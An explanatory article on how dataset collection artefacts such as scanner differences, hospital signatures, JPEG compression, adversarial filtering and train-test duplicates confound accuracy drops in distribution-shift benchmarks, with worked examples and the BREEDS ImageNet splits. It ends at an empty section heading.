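# Dataset collection artefacts in distribution shift benchmarks: how they arise, how to avoid them and how to correct for them

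## What a distribution shift benchmark measures and how collection can distort it

A machine learning model learns from a collection of examples called the training set. Its builders then test it on a test set, which contains examples of the same kind that they kept out of training so that the model cannot do well by memorizing answers. Classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, are usually scored by accuracy, the share of test examples they sort correctly.

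The training and test sets normally come from the same distribution, which means roughly that the same process produced them, with the same cameras or websites, the same annotators, and the same mix of easy and hard cases. Once the model is in use, the data soon look different. For example, a model trained on X-rays of adults may be given X-rays of children, or a hospital may buy a new scanner. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it later has to process.

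A distribution shift benchmark stages such a difference on purpose. The model learns from a source distribution. The benchmark then tests it twice, on held-out examples from the source and on examples from a second distribution, the target. The result is the accuracy drop:

accuracy drop = accuracy on the source test set − accuracy on the target test set

A model with 90% accuracy on the source and 78% on the target has a drop of 12 percentage points. Some fields use scores other than accuracy but calculate the drop the same way.

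People interpret the drop in score between the two test sets as a lack of robustness to a particular change, such as fog, younger patients or a different country. This change is the intended variation, the one difference whose effect the benchmark is meant to measure. The interpretation is justified only if nothing else that affects the score differs between the test sets, and usually something does. A collection artefact is an unintended difference caused by how people gathered, filtered, labelled or stored the data. If an artefact changes together with the intended variation and also affects the score, it is a confound, and people cannot separate the two effects from the drop alone.

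### Three ways to make a target

*BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) sorts existing benchmarks by where the target comes from. One source is corrupted inputs, and the standard example is ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow and fog, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large database of labelled photographs, each at five levels of severity. The objects and labels stay the same and only the look of the images changes, so this is a covariate shift. In a semantic shift, the classes or concepts themselves change.

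Another way is to use a dataset that somebody else collected for the same task, for instance to test a classifier trained on ImageNet on photographs from PASCAL VOC, an older object recognition dataset. ImageNet-V2, a new test set collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure, also belongs in this category. Such targets are realistic, but they differ from the training data in many respects at once. *INCONVENIENT* (2026), a benchmark for tabular data, describes the natural shifts in earlier benchmarks as mixtures of changes in the inputs, in the frequencies of the answers and in the relation between inputs and answers.

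The remaining way to create a shift is to keep the classes but change the kinds of example within them, which is called a subpopulation shift. For example, a model might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers and then be tested on Dalmatians. The BREEDS benchmarks do this by dividing up ImageNet, so they need no new data.

### One drop, several causes

The difficulty is ensuring that the shift is "caused solely by the intended input variations", as Santurkar and colleagues put it. Crafting a synthetic transformation or collecting new data can introduce other factors.

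Collection can distort a corruption benchmark even though its builder writes the code that corrupts the images. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with added noise also carries some compression damage. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) compared the published files with the same corruptions applied in memory. At the middle severity of the contrast corruption, a standard network scored 53.9% in memory and 42.0% on the files. JPEG compression appears to cause this drop of about 12 points, which could be mistaken for sensitivity to contrast.

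Compression can change which model looks more robust. With the mildest fog applied in memory, the standard network scored 67.3% and a network trained on noisy images scored 65.1%. On the compressed files, the standard network scored 61.3%, below the other network's 62.9%. A later comparison of many models, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), therefore treats in-memory and on-disk corruptions as separate tests.

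When training and test data are collected independently, a drop in performance can have many more causes. In *From Adults to Children*, Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026) trained eight image models on chest X-rays of adults and tested them on a separate dataset of children's X-rays. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks an image with a given finding above one without it (50% is guessing). Every model lost more than 10 points, and the best fell from about 92% to about 79%. But the labelling differed as well as the patients' ages. Three radiologists read each adult training image, and the benchmark counts a disease as present if any of them reported it, whereas only one radiologist read each child's image. "Pneumonia" in the children's data also merges three separate labels. Inácio and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that they cannot isolate the effect of age from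 dataset differences such as image acquisition.

Other papers are less careful. *SAGE* (2026) introduces a set of South Asian endoscopy images and uses it to test models trained on European ones. One model's F1 score, a measure of classification quality that runs from 0 to 1, fell by 0.75. The paper presents this under the heading of population shift and concludes that the field needs more geographically diverse data. That may well be true, but the datasets used different categories, which the researchers mapped onto one another by hierarchy and expert judgement. That mapping could account for much of the drop, and the experiment has no condition that separates its effect from that of the change in population.

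The source score can also be misleading. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a model on chest X-rays from two American institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Much of this apparent drop arose because pooling two hospitals with very different pneumonia rates had inflated the source score. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so sorting the pooled test images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The model's AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, both lower than in Indiana. The three sites also differed in their patients' ages and in how they turned written reports into labels, and Zech and colleagues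 say they could not fully assess which other factors contributed.

### Two hospitals and two scanners

Suppose a model is trained on patients from hospital A, all scanned on scanner X, and scores 90% on other patients from A scanned on X. At hospital B, which uses scanner Y, it scores 78%. The benchmark's builder wants to measure the effect of a new patient population and reports a drop of 12 points. But either the change in patients or the change in scanner could account for the whole drop, or each could account for part of it. Testing more patients at B would make the 78% estimate more precise, but it wouldn't show how much of the drop each change caused.

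A third test would. Suppose hospital A sends some of its patients through a scanner of type Y, and the model scores 85% on those images. Then:

- from A on X to A on Y, only the scanner changes: 90 − 85 = 5 points
- from A on Y to B on Y, only the patients change: 85 − 78 = 7 points

The images of A's patients on scanner Y are a control set, meaning data gathered with the new procedure but without the intended variation. They show how the procedure alone affects accuracy.

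The two parts add up to 12 by arithmetic, whatever the numbers. To call them *the* effect of the scanner and *the* effect of the patients takes an assumption, namely that the two do not interact: the scanner must cost the same number of points whoever lies in it. A fourth test, B's patients on scanner X, can check this. Without interaction the score there would be 83%. Suppose it is 80%:

| | Scanner X | Scanner Y | Cost of the scanner |
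|---|---|---|---|
| Patients of A | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| Patients of B | 80% | 78% | 2 points |
| Cost of the patients | 10 points | 7 points | |

Perhaps scanner Y blurs small lesions, and A sees more of them. The change in patients then lowers performance by 7 or 10 points, depending on the scanner, and both figures are correct. In *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) expect interactions of this kind between image acquisition and annotation. They use Shapley values, which average a factor's effect over every order in which the factors could change. In this example, that attributes 8.5 points of the drop to the patients and 3.5 to the scanner. The division is fair in a defined sense, but it is an average over situations, so a hospital that owns only scanner Y would find the 7-point figure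 more useful.

*Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites* (Yamashita, Yahata and colleagues, 2019) reports a real version of the third test. Participants and scanners varied together from site to site in the study's database of brain scans, so the researchers scanned the same nine healthy men at each of 12 sites to separate the two effects. They then modelled each measured connection between brain regions as a sum of separate contributions from the scanner, the site's choice of participants, the disorder and a few other terms, again assuming no interaction. Scanner and protocol differences had a typical size of 0.041 on the study's scale, compared with 0.021 to 0.027 for differences in who took part and 0.030 to 0.038 for the psychiatric disorders the database was meant to reveal. These figures describe the measurements, not a model's accuracy, but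 a classifier trained on such data could easily learn to detect the scanner instead of the illness.

The device does not always matter so much. Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology*, scanned the same 339 glass slides from Iraqi patients with three scanners. The cancer grades a model assigned barely depended on the scanner. Agreement between scanners averaged 0.905 to 0.956, depending on the model, where 1 is perfect. Since the tissue was identical each time, this is good evidence that scanner type did little harm there, which a single score on Iraqi slides could not have shown.

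Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, point out that for a model already in use, the same observed shift can come from a changed population or from a fault in the pipeline that prepares its inputs. The distinction matters in practice because repairing the pipeline removes the shift only if the pipeline caused it.

### Where the subject began

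The systematic study of these problems in image recognition goes back to 2011, when Torralba and Efros asked in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* how well the field's popular datasets represented the visual world they were all meant to sample. They had noticed that a simple classifier could often identify which dataset an image came from. They proposed four biases to explain why models trained on one dataset performed poorly on others.

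Selection bias concerns which images are included. One collection leans towards street scenes, another towards nature or whatever a keyword search returns, and ImageNet's car images include a lot of racing cars. Capture bias concerns how photographers take pictures. They tend to put the object in the middle of the frame, and a Google image search for "mug" returned almost only mugs with the handle on the right. Label bias arises because categories have vague boundaries, so one annotator writes "grass" where another writes "lawn".

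The fourth is negative set bias. A classifier learns what a boat is partly from pictures of things that are not boats. Nearly every boat appears on water, so if the other pictures include no empty lakes or rivers, a classifier can do well by detecting water, and testing it on the same dataset will not reveal the problem.

To measure how much differences between datasets hurt classifiers, Torralba and Efros took six datasets that all contained cars and people. For the car classification task, they trained one classifier per dataset, on 500 images with a car and 2,000 without, and tested each classifier on all six datasets. They scored the classifiers by average precision, which reaches 100% when every image with a car is ranked above every image without one. With 50 car images among 1,050 test images, a random ranking would score about 5%.

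| Trained on | Tested on the same dataset | Mean over the other five |
|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 19.8 |
| LabelMe | 34.0 | 24.5 |
| PASCAL VOC | 35.2 | 32.6 |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 |
| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 26.7 |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 26.8 |
| Mean | 53.4 | 27.5 |

On average the score halved, from 53.4 on a classifier's own dataset to 27.5 on the others. Scores for a single classifier are harder to interpret, because they mix the effect of changing datasets with the difficulty of each test set. The PASCAL car classifier scored 35.2 on its own test set but 43.9 on ImageNet and 44.2 on Caltech-101, whose cars were easier to recognise. In the matching experiment with people, the ImageNet classifier scored 20.7 on its own test set and 33.9 on the other datasets. The overall means are more reliable because every test set counts equally in both, so differences in difficulty alone cannot produce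 the gap between them.

The design could not show which bias caused the loss. Moving from Caltech-101 to LabelMe changes the choice of images, the photographers' habits, the labelling and the negative examples all at once, just as moving from hospital A to hospital B changes both the patients and the scanner. Torralba and Efros wrote only that there were "likely several culprits".

They tested one of the four biases, the choice of negatives, separately. In a car detection task, where the program has to locate the car in the image, they kept each dataset's own cars in the test and drew the negatives (examples without a car) from all six datasets combined. The score fell from 67.6 to 53.8 for SUN09, from 62.4 to 51.3 for LabelMe and from 56.3 to 47.1 for PASCAL. It did not change for Caltech-101 and rose slightly for ImageNet. The average drop over the six datasets was about 6 points, compared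 with about 28 when testing on a different dataset altogether in the same task. The two experiments are not strictly comparable, but unfamiliar negatives in the test set seem to account for only a small part of the loss. The effects of selection, capture and label bias were not separated from one another.

*Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias*, by Khosla, Zhou and colleagues, deliberately leaves the different kinds of dataset bias combined. It treats each dataset as a biased sample of one visual world and gives the classifier for dataset *i* the weights *w_i* = *w_vw* + Δ*_i*, where *w_vw* is common to all the datasets and Δ*_i* absorbs what is specific to dataset *i*. On unseen datasets, the common weights beat ordinary training on the pooled data by 2.8% in average precision. This is enough for someone who wants a better classifier, but it doesn't show what a benchmark measured, because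 Δ*_i* combines the effects of racing cars, centred objects and annotators' habits in a single vector.

Larger datasets have not removed the gap. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) repeats the cross-dataset experiment on ImageNet and five other modern collections. The six share no common set of labels, so the comparison uses the error of a training method that needs no labels. The model trained on a given collection always had the lowest error on that collection. On the photo collection YFCC, for example, its error was 1.761, against 1.941 for the next best model. Because the gap appears without labels, disagreement between labellers cannot explain it, but the choice of images, the photographers' habits and the handling of the files still could.

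## Where in the collection pipeline unintended differences enter

Dataset builders choose where to look for examples, a device records them, a person or program decides which ones to keep, software saves them as files, and somebody divides the files into training and test sets. Artefacts can enter at every stage. Those that raise the source score or lower the target score widen the accuracy drop and make a model look less robust, while those that do the opposite narrow the drop and can hide a real weakness.

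### Sources that go with labels

Large datasets often pool several sources, which rarely contain each class in the same proportion. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, give the example of a model that detects mentions of substance abuse in clinical notes from two sites. Suppose one site selected notes likely to contain such mentions. The model can then do well by recognising that site's notes, perhaps from an acronym its doctors use, and predicting substance abuse for all of them. When the site later sends its ordinary notes, the model predicts substance abuse far too often.

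Tan and colleagues call this provenance shift. The sources stay the same, but the frequency of the label within each source changes. They split the prediction that a model makes from irrelevant features, such as the acronym, into two parts:

P(label | features) = Σ P(label | source) × P(source | features), summed over the sources

After the shift, the model can still infer the source from the features, but the label frequency it learned for that source is out of date.

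To measure the damage, they built training sets in which the positive label was four times as common in one source as in the other, and test sets with the ratio reversed. In both the training and test sets, half the examples were positive and half came from each source, so only the link between source and label changed. A classifier that recognised only the source would be 80% accurate before the reversal and 20% accurate after it.

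Real models also use the content. Tan and colleagues measured accuracy in the group of examples a model handles worst (worst-group accuracy). After the reversal, standard training averaged 0.57 over three datasets (drug abuse in clinical notes, deaths in hospital and hate speech). The score on the reversed test set never approached the score on the unreversed one during training. Discarding training examples until source and label were no longer correlated raised the average to 0.65, while the best of fifteen more elaborate methods reached 0.62. Balancing the sources is therefore a good remedy, although much of the error remains.

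In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found that early systems for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied on confounding factors rather than signs of disease. The systems appeared accurate but failed in new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues blame the way researchers had obtained the training data, which created "a nearly ideal scenario" for learning shortcuts.

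Taking all the images from one region doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) reports that models trained on a second dataset, whose images came from a single region, showed a corresponding drop in performance on external data. Careful curation may do more. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test for one difference between the positive and negative images. They detected differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, and none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three may still contain other kinds of shortcuts.

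A link between source and label can also hide a drop in performance. If the target dataset has the same link as the training data, a model that uses it as a shortcut will still perform well and appear robust. DeGrave and colleagues therefore warn that testing on external data is not enough to establish that a model relies on signs of the disease.

### Scanners and hospitals

Different devices can produce distinguishable data even when they record the same kind of subject. In *Name that manufacturer*, Biondetti, Gauriau and colleagues (2020) collected 782 head CT scans, half from General Electric (GE) scanners and half from Siemens scanners. The two groups had similar distributions of age and gender. A small neural network identified the manufacturer about 98% of the time.

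To find out whether this mattered for diagnosis, they inserted an artificial sphere, resembling a tumour or a bleed, into half of the scans from each manufacturer. Models then classified each scan by whether it contained a sphere. Smaller and fainter spheres made the task harder. Because the same program drew the spheres in both groups, differences in disease could not affect the result.

| Trained on | Task | Accuracy on the same manufacturer | Accuracy on the other manufacturer | Drop |
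|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE | Easy | 98.6% | 83.3% | 15.3 |
| GE | Medium | 92.5% | 70.0% | 22.5 |
| GE | Hard | 88.1% | 67.9% | 20.2 |
| Siemens | Easy | 95.9% | 95.7% | 0.2 |
| Siemens | Medium | 78.0% | 84.0% | −6.0 |
| Siemens | Hard | 65.2% | 58.2% | 7.0 |

Models trained on GE scans lost 15 to 23 points on Siemens scans, mostly through false alarms. On the medium and hard tasks, they reported a sphere in more than half of the Siemens scans that had none. Models trained on Siemens scans lost almost nothing on GE scans on the easy task and gained 6 points on the medium one. If a benchmark used training scans from a GE hospital and test scans from a Siemens hospital, a drop caused by the scanner could therefore be mistaken for an effect of the patients. With the hospitals reversed, the change of scanner could hide a real drop of several points. These figures are rough because each test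 set held only 81 scans and many training runs failed on the harder tasks, so the table averages the six best models.

In pathology, differences between hospitals enter the data before slides are scanned, because laboratories preserve samples differently and leave them in each stain for different lengths of time. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) studied this in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a collection of more than 20,000 digital slides from many hospitals. A network could identify which site had submitted a slide with an AUC between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the cancer. After standard colour normalisation, the average AUC was still above 0.85 for every cancer.

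They then trained models to predict 58 features of the patients and tumours, and tested them with both ordinary and preserved-site cross-validation. Ordinary cross-validation lets slides from one site appear in both the training and the test data. Preserved-site cross-validation keeps all of a site's slides together, so a model is never tested on a site it was trained on. They used an optimisation program to group the sites so that each feature was spread as evenly as possible across the groups.

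Under ordinary cross-validation, 56 of the features appeared predictable. When training and test data came from different sites, the AUC fell for 51 of them, and 20 were no longer detectable. For breast cancer, the AUC for predicting a patient's genetic ancestry fell from 0.798 to 0.507, close to chance. Features that pathologists can see under a microscope, such as tumour grade, mostly remained predictable. This pattern suggests that models relied on site differences when the tissue contained little information about a feature. Some of the decline could come from real differences between the sites' patients, as Howard and colleagues acknowledge, or from uneven groups, which affected 7 of the 58 features.

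If the source test set shares its hospitals with the training set and the target test set doesn't, the hospital shortcut inflates the source score, as in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues. The drop from source to target then includes the loss of that shortcut, whatever the intended variation was. Splitting the source data so that no hospital appears in both the training and test sets removes this part of the drop.

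### Newer pathology models

Many pathology systems now start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on huge numbers of mostly unlabelled images. Other researchers train their own classifiers on its features, the list of numbers it outputs for each image. Despite the scale of pretraining, these features still contain information about which hospital an image came from. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 such models on tissue of 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres and found robustness deficits in all of them. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part in the work, reports that the hospital could be predicted from the models' features with 88 to 98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier labelled clearly malignant tissue as normal because it came from a hospital the classifier had associated with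 healthy tissue.

A network's features can identify the institution a slide came from even if the network was never trained on medical images. *Biased data, biased AI* describes a test on 8,579 TCGA slides from more than 140 institutions. Features from a network pretrained on images of non-medical objects identified the institution with 70% accuracy. Features from a network of the same design trained to classify TCGA cancers did so with more than 86% accuracy.

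Being able to read the hospital from a model's features does not prove that a classifier will rely on it. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, therefore measured which signal is stronger when the two compete. For each small image of tissue, they took the average distance in the model's feature space to the five nearest images of the same tissue class from other hospitals (*d_tissue*), and to the five nearest images of a different class from the same hospital (*d_hospital*). The margin is

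margin = (*d_hospital* − *d_tissue*) / (*d_hospital* + *d_tissue*)

The score is positive when the tissue matters more than the hospital and negative when it matters less. On Camelyon, a set of 20,400 images of normal and cancerous tissue, the share of images where the tissue did not matter more ranged from 9.2% for the best of 20 models to 99.3% for the worst.

Grisi and colleagues also trained classifiers on data in which hospital and diagnosis were increasingly correlated. Models with higher margins lost less accuracy. Across the three benchmarks, the rank correlation between margin and retained performance was 0.88 to 0.93 on hospitals present in the training data and 0.64 to 0.85 on unseen hospitals. Grisi and colleagues expected the weaker correlation on unseen hospitals, because models there lose accuracy both because the shortcut fails and because new data is ordinarily harder.

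For soft tissue tumours, *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* found several foundation models encouragingly robust to controlled variation in staining and scanning, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied staining. Losses between real hospitals could still be larger, because hospitals also differ in other ways.

### Keeping the images that a model gets wrong

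Dataset builders then choose which of the collected candidates to keep. Human annotators' votes are noisy, and an image can fit several labels. But filtering with a model creates a different problem.

ImageNet-A is the standard example of adversarial filtering. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* explains that the dataset's builders downloaded many labelled photographs from Flickr, iNaturalist and other sites, and kept only those that ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, got wrong. This filtering would make ResNet-50 look fragile even if the downloaded photographs were no different from its training data, because only its mistakes remain.

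Other models suffer to the extent that they make the same mistakes. Another model's accuracy on the filtered set is

accuracy = 1 − P(model wrong | filter wrong)

Suppose ResNet-50, model A and model B each misclassify 200 of 1,000 candidate photographs. Model A shares 150 of its mistakes with ResNet-50, and model B shares 80.

| | All 1,000 candidates | The 200 that the filter keeps |
|---|---|---|
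| ResNet-50 | 80% | 0% |
| Model A | 80% | 25% |
| Model B | 80% | 60% |

The three models are equally accurate on the candidates, but model B now looks far more robust than model A. The difference reflects only how much each model resembles the filter.

*Measuring Robustness* tested 204 ImageNet models on test sets including ImageNet-A, which was filtered to keep images that ResNet-50 misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet images scored close to chance on ImageNet-A (0.5%, with 200 classes). Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each additional point on ImageNet brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. On test sets built without such a filter, the initial drops in accuracy were smaller but shrank more slowly as models improved on ImageNet. The sharp bend in the curve at ResNet-50's accuracy is strong evidence that the filtering shaped the results. It is weaker evidence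 that models score poorly because they resemble ResNet-50, since the curve orders models by accuracy and not by how many mistakes they share with ResNet-50.

Adversarial filtering is still useful for finding failures. Most photographs a builder downloads will be easy, and a set of hard ones leaves room to see improvement. But the drop in accuracy on such a set is a poor measure of how much the new photographs differ from the old. The builder can measure that difference by also testing models on a random sample of the candidates, taken before filtering.

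A dataset builder who suspects labelling mistakes might discard every image where a model's prediction differs from the label. This removes some bad labels, but also correctly labelled images that the model misclassifies. Removing those images hides a drop in accuracy, so the model and others like it will look more robust than they are.

### File formats and image sizes

How builders save their files can affect results as much as what the files contain. The best documented case is the detection of AI-generated images. GenImage, a common benchmark for this task, combines photographs from ImageNet with images from eight generators. Researchers train a detector on images from one generator and test it on images from the others, so the generator is the intended difference between training and test data.

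Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, noticed that the photographs were JPEG files, which lose some detail through compression, while the generated images were PNG files, which lose none. The photographs also came in many sizes, while each generator produced squares of a single size, from 128 to 1,024 pixels wide depending on the generator.

In a first test, detectors trained on GenImage classified many generated images as photographs after the images were compressed, even at a high quality setting. But compression might have destroyed the traces that generators leave, so this result alone did not show that the detectors were responding to JPEG compression.

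Grommelt and colleagues therefore tested detectors on uncompressed real photographs of faces, which contain no generator traces for compression to destroy. A detector trained on images from the generator Midjourney correctly classified 80.5% of the photographs as natural. After light compression it classified 94.8% correctly, and after heavy compression 100%. The detector had evidently learned to treat compression as a sign of a real photograph. In a similar test, detectors did worse on photographs close in size to the generated images they were trained on.

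To remove both differences, they kept only photographs with one JPEG quality setting and compressed the generated images to match. They also kept only photographs close to 512 by 512 pixels, the output size of three of the generators, and balanced the subjects of the images. Although this cut the training data from about 320,000 images to 75,000, average accuracy across the test generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for a ResNet-50 detector and from 74.1% to 85.8% for the newer Swin-T. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because they also compressed the PNG files in the test data when testing the new detectors. Matching the compression alone had improved accuracy on other generators only slightly.

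Image size distorted the results in both directions, which the averages don't show. The original detectors did badly on many generators with other image sizes, which exaggerated the drop between generators. But detectors trained on Stable Diffusion did very well on Wukong, which also produces 512-pixel images. With the sizes matched, their accuracy on Wukong fell by about 7 points, so the shared image size had hidden part of the difference between the two generators.

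Later work has adopted similar controls. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) reports results separately for datasets with compressed and uncompressed real images. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) describes tests on raw files and on a version of GenImage with matched compression. It also uses images generated from automatic descriptions of real ones, so that both classes have similar content. Matching the format does not remove differences in content, and as Grommelt and colleagues point out, a detector could still learn to separate the style of ImageNet photographs from the style of the images that trained the generator. Resizing images to a common size also leaves its own traces.

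### Training images that return in the test set

When builders collect images from the web, the same picture often turns up more than once, perhaps cropped or with altered colours. If one copy lands in the training set and another in the source test set, a model can classify the second from memory. It usually can't do this on the target test set, which is collected separately.

Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, looked for test images with duplicates in the training set in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two popular sets of tiny images with 10 and 100 classes. They used a neural network to find the most similar training image for each test image, and a person then inspected the closest pairs. Of the 10,000 test images in each dataset, 286 in CIFAR-10 and 891 in CIFAR-100 had a duplicate in the training set. Including duplicates within the test sets, the shares were 3.3% and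 10%. The count depends on what qualifies as a duplicate. Barz and Denzler mention an earlier estimate of 8% for CIFAR-10.

One of Barz and Denzler's models, ResNet-110, had an error rate of 0% on the CIFAR-10 duplicates, compared with 5.3% on the whole test set. On CIFAR-100, the rates were 2.9% and 26.1%. They then replaced the duplicates with new images from the collection that CIFAR came from. Averaged over six models, the error rate rose by 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100. The duplicates therefore distorted the models' scores much more than their ranking, which barely changed.

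Not all of this rise comes from memorisation. The amount by which duplicates inflate accuracy is roughly

inflation = share of duplicates × (error on other images − error on duplicates)

For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, this gives a rise of 0.089 × (28.3 − 2.9), or about 2.3 points, but the actual rise was 3.2. On CIFAR-10 it gives about 0.15 points, but the actual rise was 0.51. The replacement images must therefore have been harder than the remaining originals. On CIFAR-10 the model got about 16% of the replacements wrong, compared with 5.4% of the remaining originals. This is probably because Barz and Denzler rejected any candidate that closely resembled an existing image, which favours unusual pictures. Replacing the images corrected one artefact but introduced another, which had the larger effect on CIFAR-10.

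Duplicates between the training data and the *target* would hide a drop in performance, which is a natural worry with models trained on hundreds of millions of web images. For one such model, *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) found that removing near-duplicates from the test sets after training barely changed the results. Overlap may matter more in pathology. In a comparison by Grisi and colleagues, Midnight-12k, a model pretrained only on TCGA, came seventh of 20 on Camelyon but first on a benchmark drawn from TCGA. They suspect that overlap partly explains this, although the model also came first on a third benchmark and other models pretrained on TCGA gained no similar advantage.

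| Stage | Artefact | Effect on the measured drop | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing sources | Source and label are correlated in training | Widens it if the target breaks the link, hides it if the target has the same link | Balance the labels within each source |
| Recording | The target comes from another scanner | Either, depending on the scanners | Record some of the same subjects on both |
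| Recording | The source test set shares hospitals with the training set | Widens it | Keep each hospital's data on one side of the split |
| Filtering | The target keeps only what a model got wrong | Widens it, most for models with similar mistakes | Also test on unfiltered candidates |
| Filtering | The target excludes what a model got wrong | Hides it | Have people check the disputed labels |
| Saving | Format or size differs between the classes | Widens it if the target lacks the difference, hides it if the target has it too | Match format, compression and size |
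| Splitting | Training examples recur in the source test set | Widens it | Search for near-duplicates and remove them |
| Splitting | Training examples recur in the target | Hides it | Run the same search on the target |

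## Splitting one dataset instead of collecting a second

A benchmark builder can avoid many of these artefacts by splitting one existing dataset, training the model on some kinds of example and testing it on the others. Both parts then come from the same collection pipeline.

Santurkar and colleagues split ImageNet to create the BREEDS benchmarks. Most of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are narrow, such as "Siamese cat". They grouped these classes into broader superclasses, so the original labels show which subpopulation each photograph belongs to and the photographs don't need new annotations.

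### From WordNet to four tasks

ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, but WordNet's categories make poor superclasses for image recognition. Umbrellas and roofs are both "coverings", although they look nothing alike. Categories at the same depth can differ greatly in breadth. For example, the branch under "dog" is 25 times larger than the one under "cat". A word can also have several parents. In an earlier automatic grouping based on WordNet, "covering" and "commodity" shared 49 ImageNet classes, including bow ties, so a photograph of a bow tie had two correct answers.

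Santurkar and colleagues therefore edited the hierarchy by hand. They deleted abstract categories such as "covering" and reattached their members elsewhere. They also removed needless layers and added others so that "dog", "cat" and "flower" were at the same depth. They dropped a few ImageNet classes that fitted nowhere. In the finished hierarchy, every category has exactly one parent.

A program then takes all the categories at a chosen depth as superclasses and drops any with too few ImageNet classes. It samples the same number of subclasses from each remaining superclass and randomly assigns half to the source and half to the target.

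| Task | Part of the hierarchy | Superclasses | Subclasses in each (source + target) | Example superclasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | Everything | 13 | 10 + 10 | Mammal, furniture |
| Entity-30 | Everything, one level deeper | 30 | 4 + 4 | Carnivore, fruit |
| Living-17 | Living things | 17 | 2 + 2 | Bear, ape |
| Non-living-26 | Objects | 26 | 2 + 2 | Fence, ball |

For the bear superclass in Living-17, the random split put sloth bears and American black bears in the source, and polar bears and brown bears in the target. The model trains on 2,600 photographs of sloth and black bears, all labelled "bear", together with the other 16 superclasses. The source test contains 100 new photographs of the same two species, and the target test contains 100 photographs of polar and brown bears, with "bear" as the correct label in both. A model that has learned to recognise bears by their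 dark fur will do well on the source and badly on the polar bears.

### How people and networks did

Santurkar and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise the target photographs, since unrecognisable photographs could explain a large drop in accuracy. Each annotator saw 20 source photographs from each of two superclasses, without the superclass names, and then sorted 12 new photographs into the two groups. Annotators were only slightly less accurate when the new photographs came from the target, and for Entity-30 and Living-17 the difference was within the margin of error. They also did better on these tasks than on similar ones built from the original WordNet, which supports editing the hierarchy by hand.

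In the same two-way test, the best network beat the annotators on source photographs but did worse than they did on target photographs. The comparison somewhat favours the annotators because, even with the group names hidden, they already knew what animals such as polar bears look like. The target subclasses were therefore often familiar to them but new to the network.

Networks lost much more when they had to choose among all the superclasses, over 30 points in most cases. These are the 2020 results for ResNet-50 (drops calculated before rounding):

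| Task | Source | Target | Drop | Target after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 91.5% | 62.5% | 29.1 | 79.3% |
| Entity-30 | 89.3% | 51.2% | 38.1 | 77.6% |
| Living-17 | 92.4% | 58.2% | 34.2 | 86.0% |
| Non-living-26 | 88.1% | 41.8% | 46.3 | 76.6% |

For the last column, Santurkar and colleagues kept the features the network had learned from the source and retrained only its final layer on labelled target photographs. This recovered between 58% and 81% of the drop. The network had evidently learned features that could distinguish the new subclasses, but its final layer didn't use them well. Networks trained entirely on the target did even better.

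The retrained networks also help to separate difficulty from novelty. Write *A*(S→T) for the accuracy of a network trained on the source and tested on the target. Then

drop = [*A*(S→S) − *A*(T→T)] + [*A*(T→T) − *A*(S→T)]

The first bracket measures how much harder the target is for a network trained on it. The second measures how much accuracy a network loses by training on other subclasses instead. If we use the ResNet-50 with one retrained layer as a substitute for one trained on the target, the 34-point drop on Living-17 divides into about 6 points for difficulty and 28 for novelty. The 6 is probably too high, because training the whole network on the target gave better results than retraining one layer. Harder photographs therefore cannot explain most of the drop.

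Santurkar and colleagues also compared the random splits with easier ones, whose source and target subclasses were close together in the hierarchy, and harder ones, whose subclasses were far apart. Source accuracy stayed about the same, but target accuracy was considerably lower with distant subclasses. After they retrained the last layer, target accuracy was similar across the splits. The drop therefore grew with the intended variation, while the difficulty of the photographs barely changed. Because the size of the drop depends on the split, another random draw could give a different figure.

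### Later models

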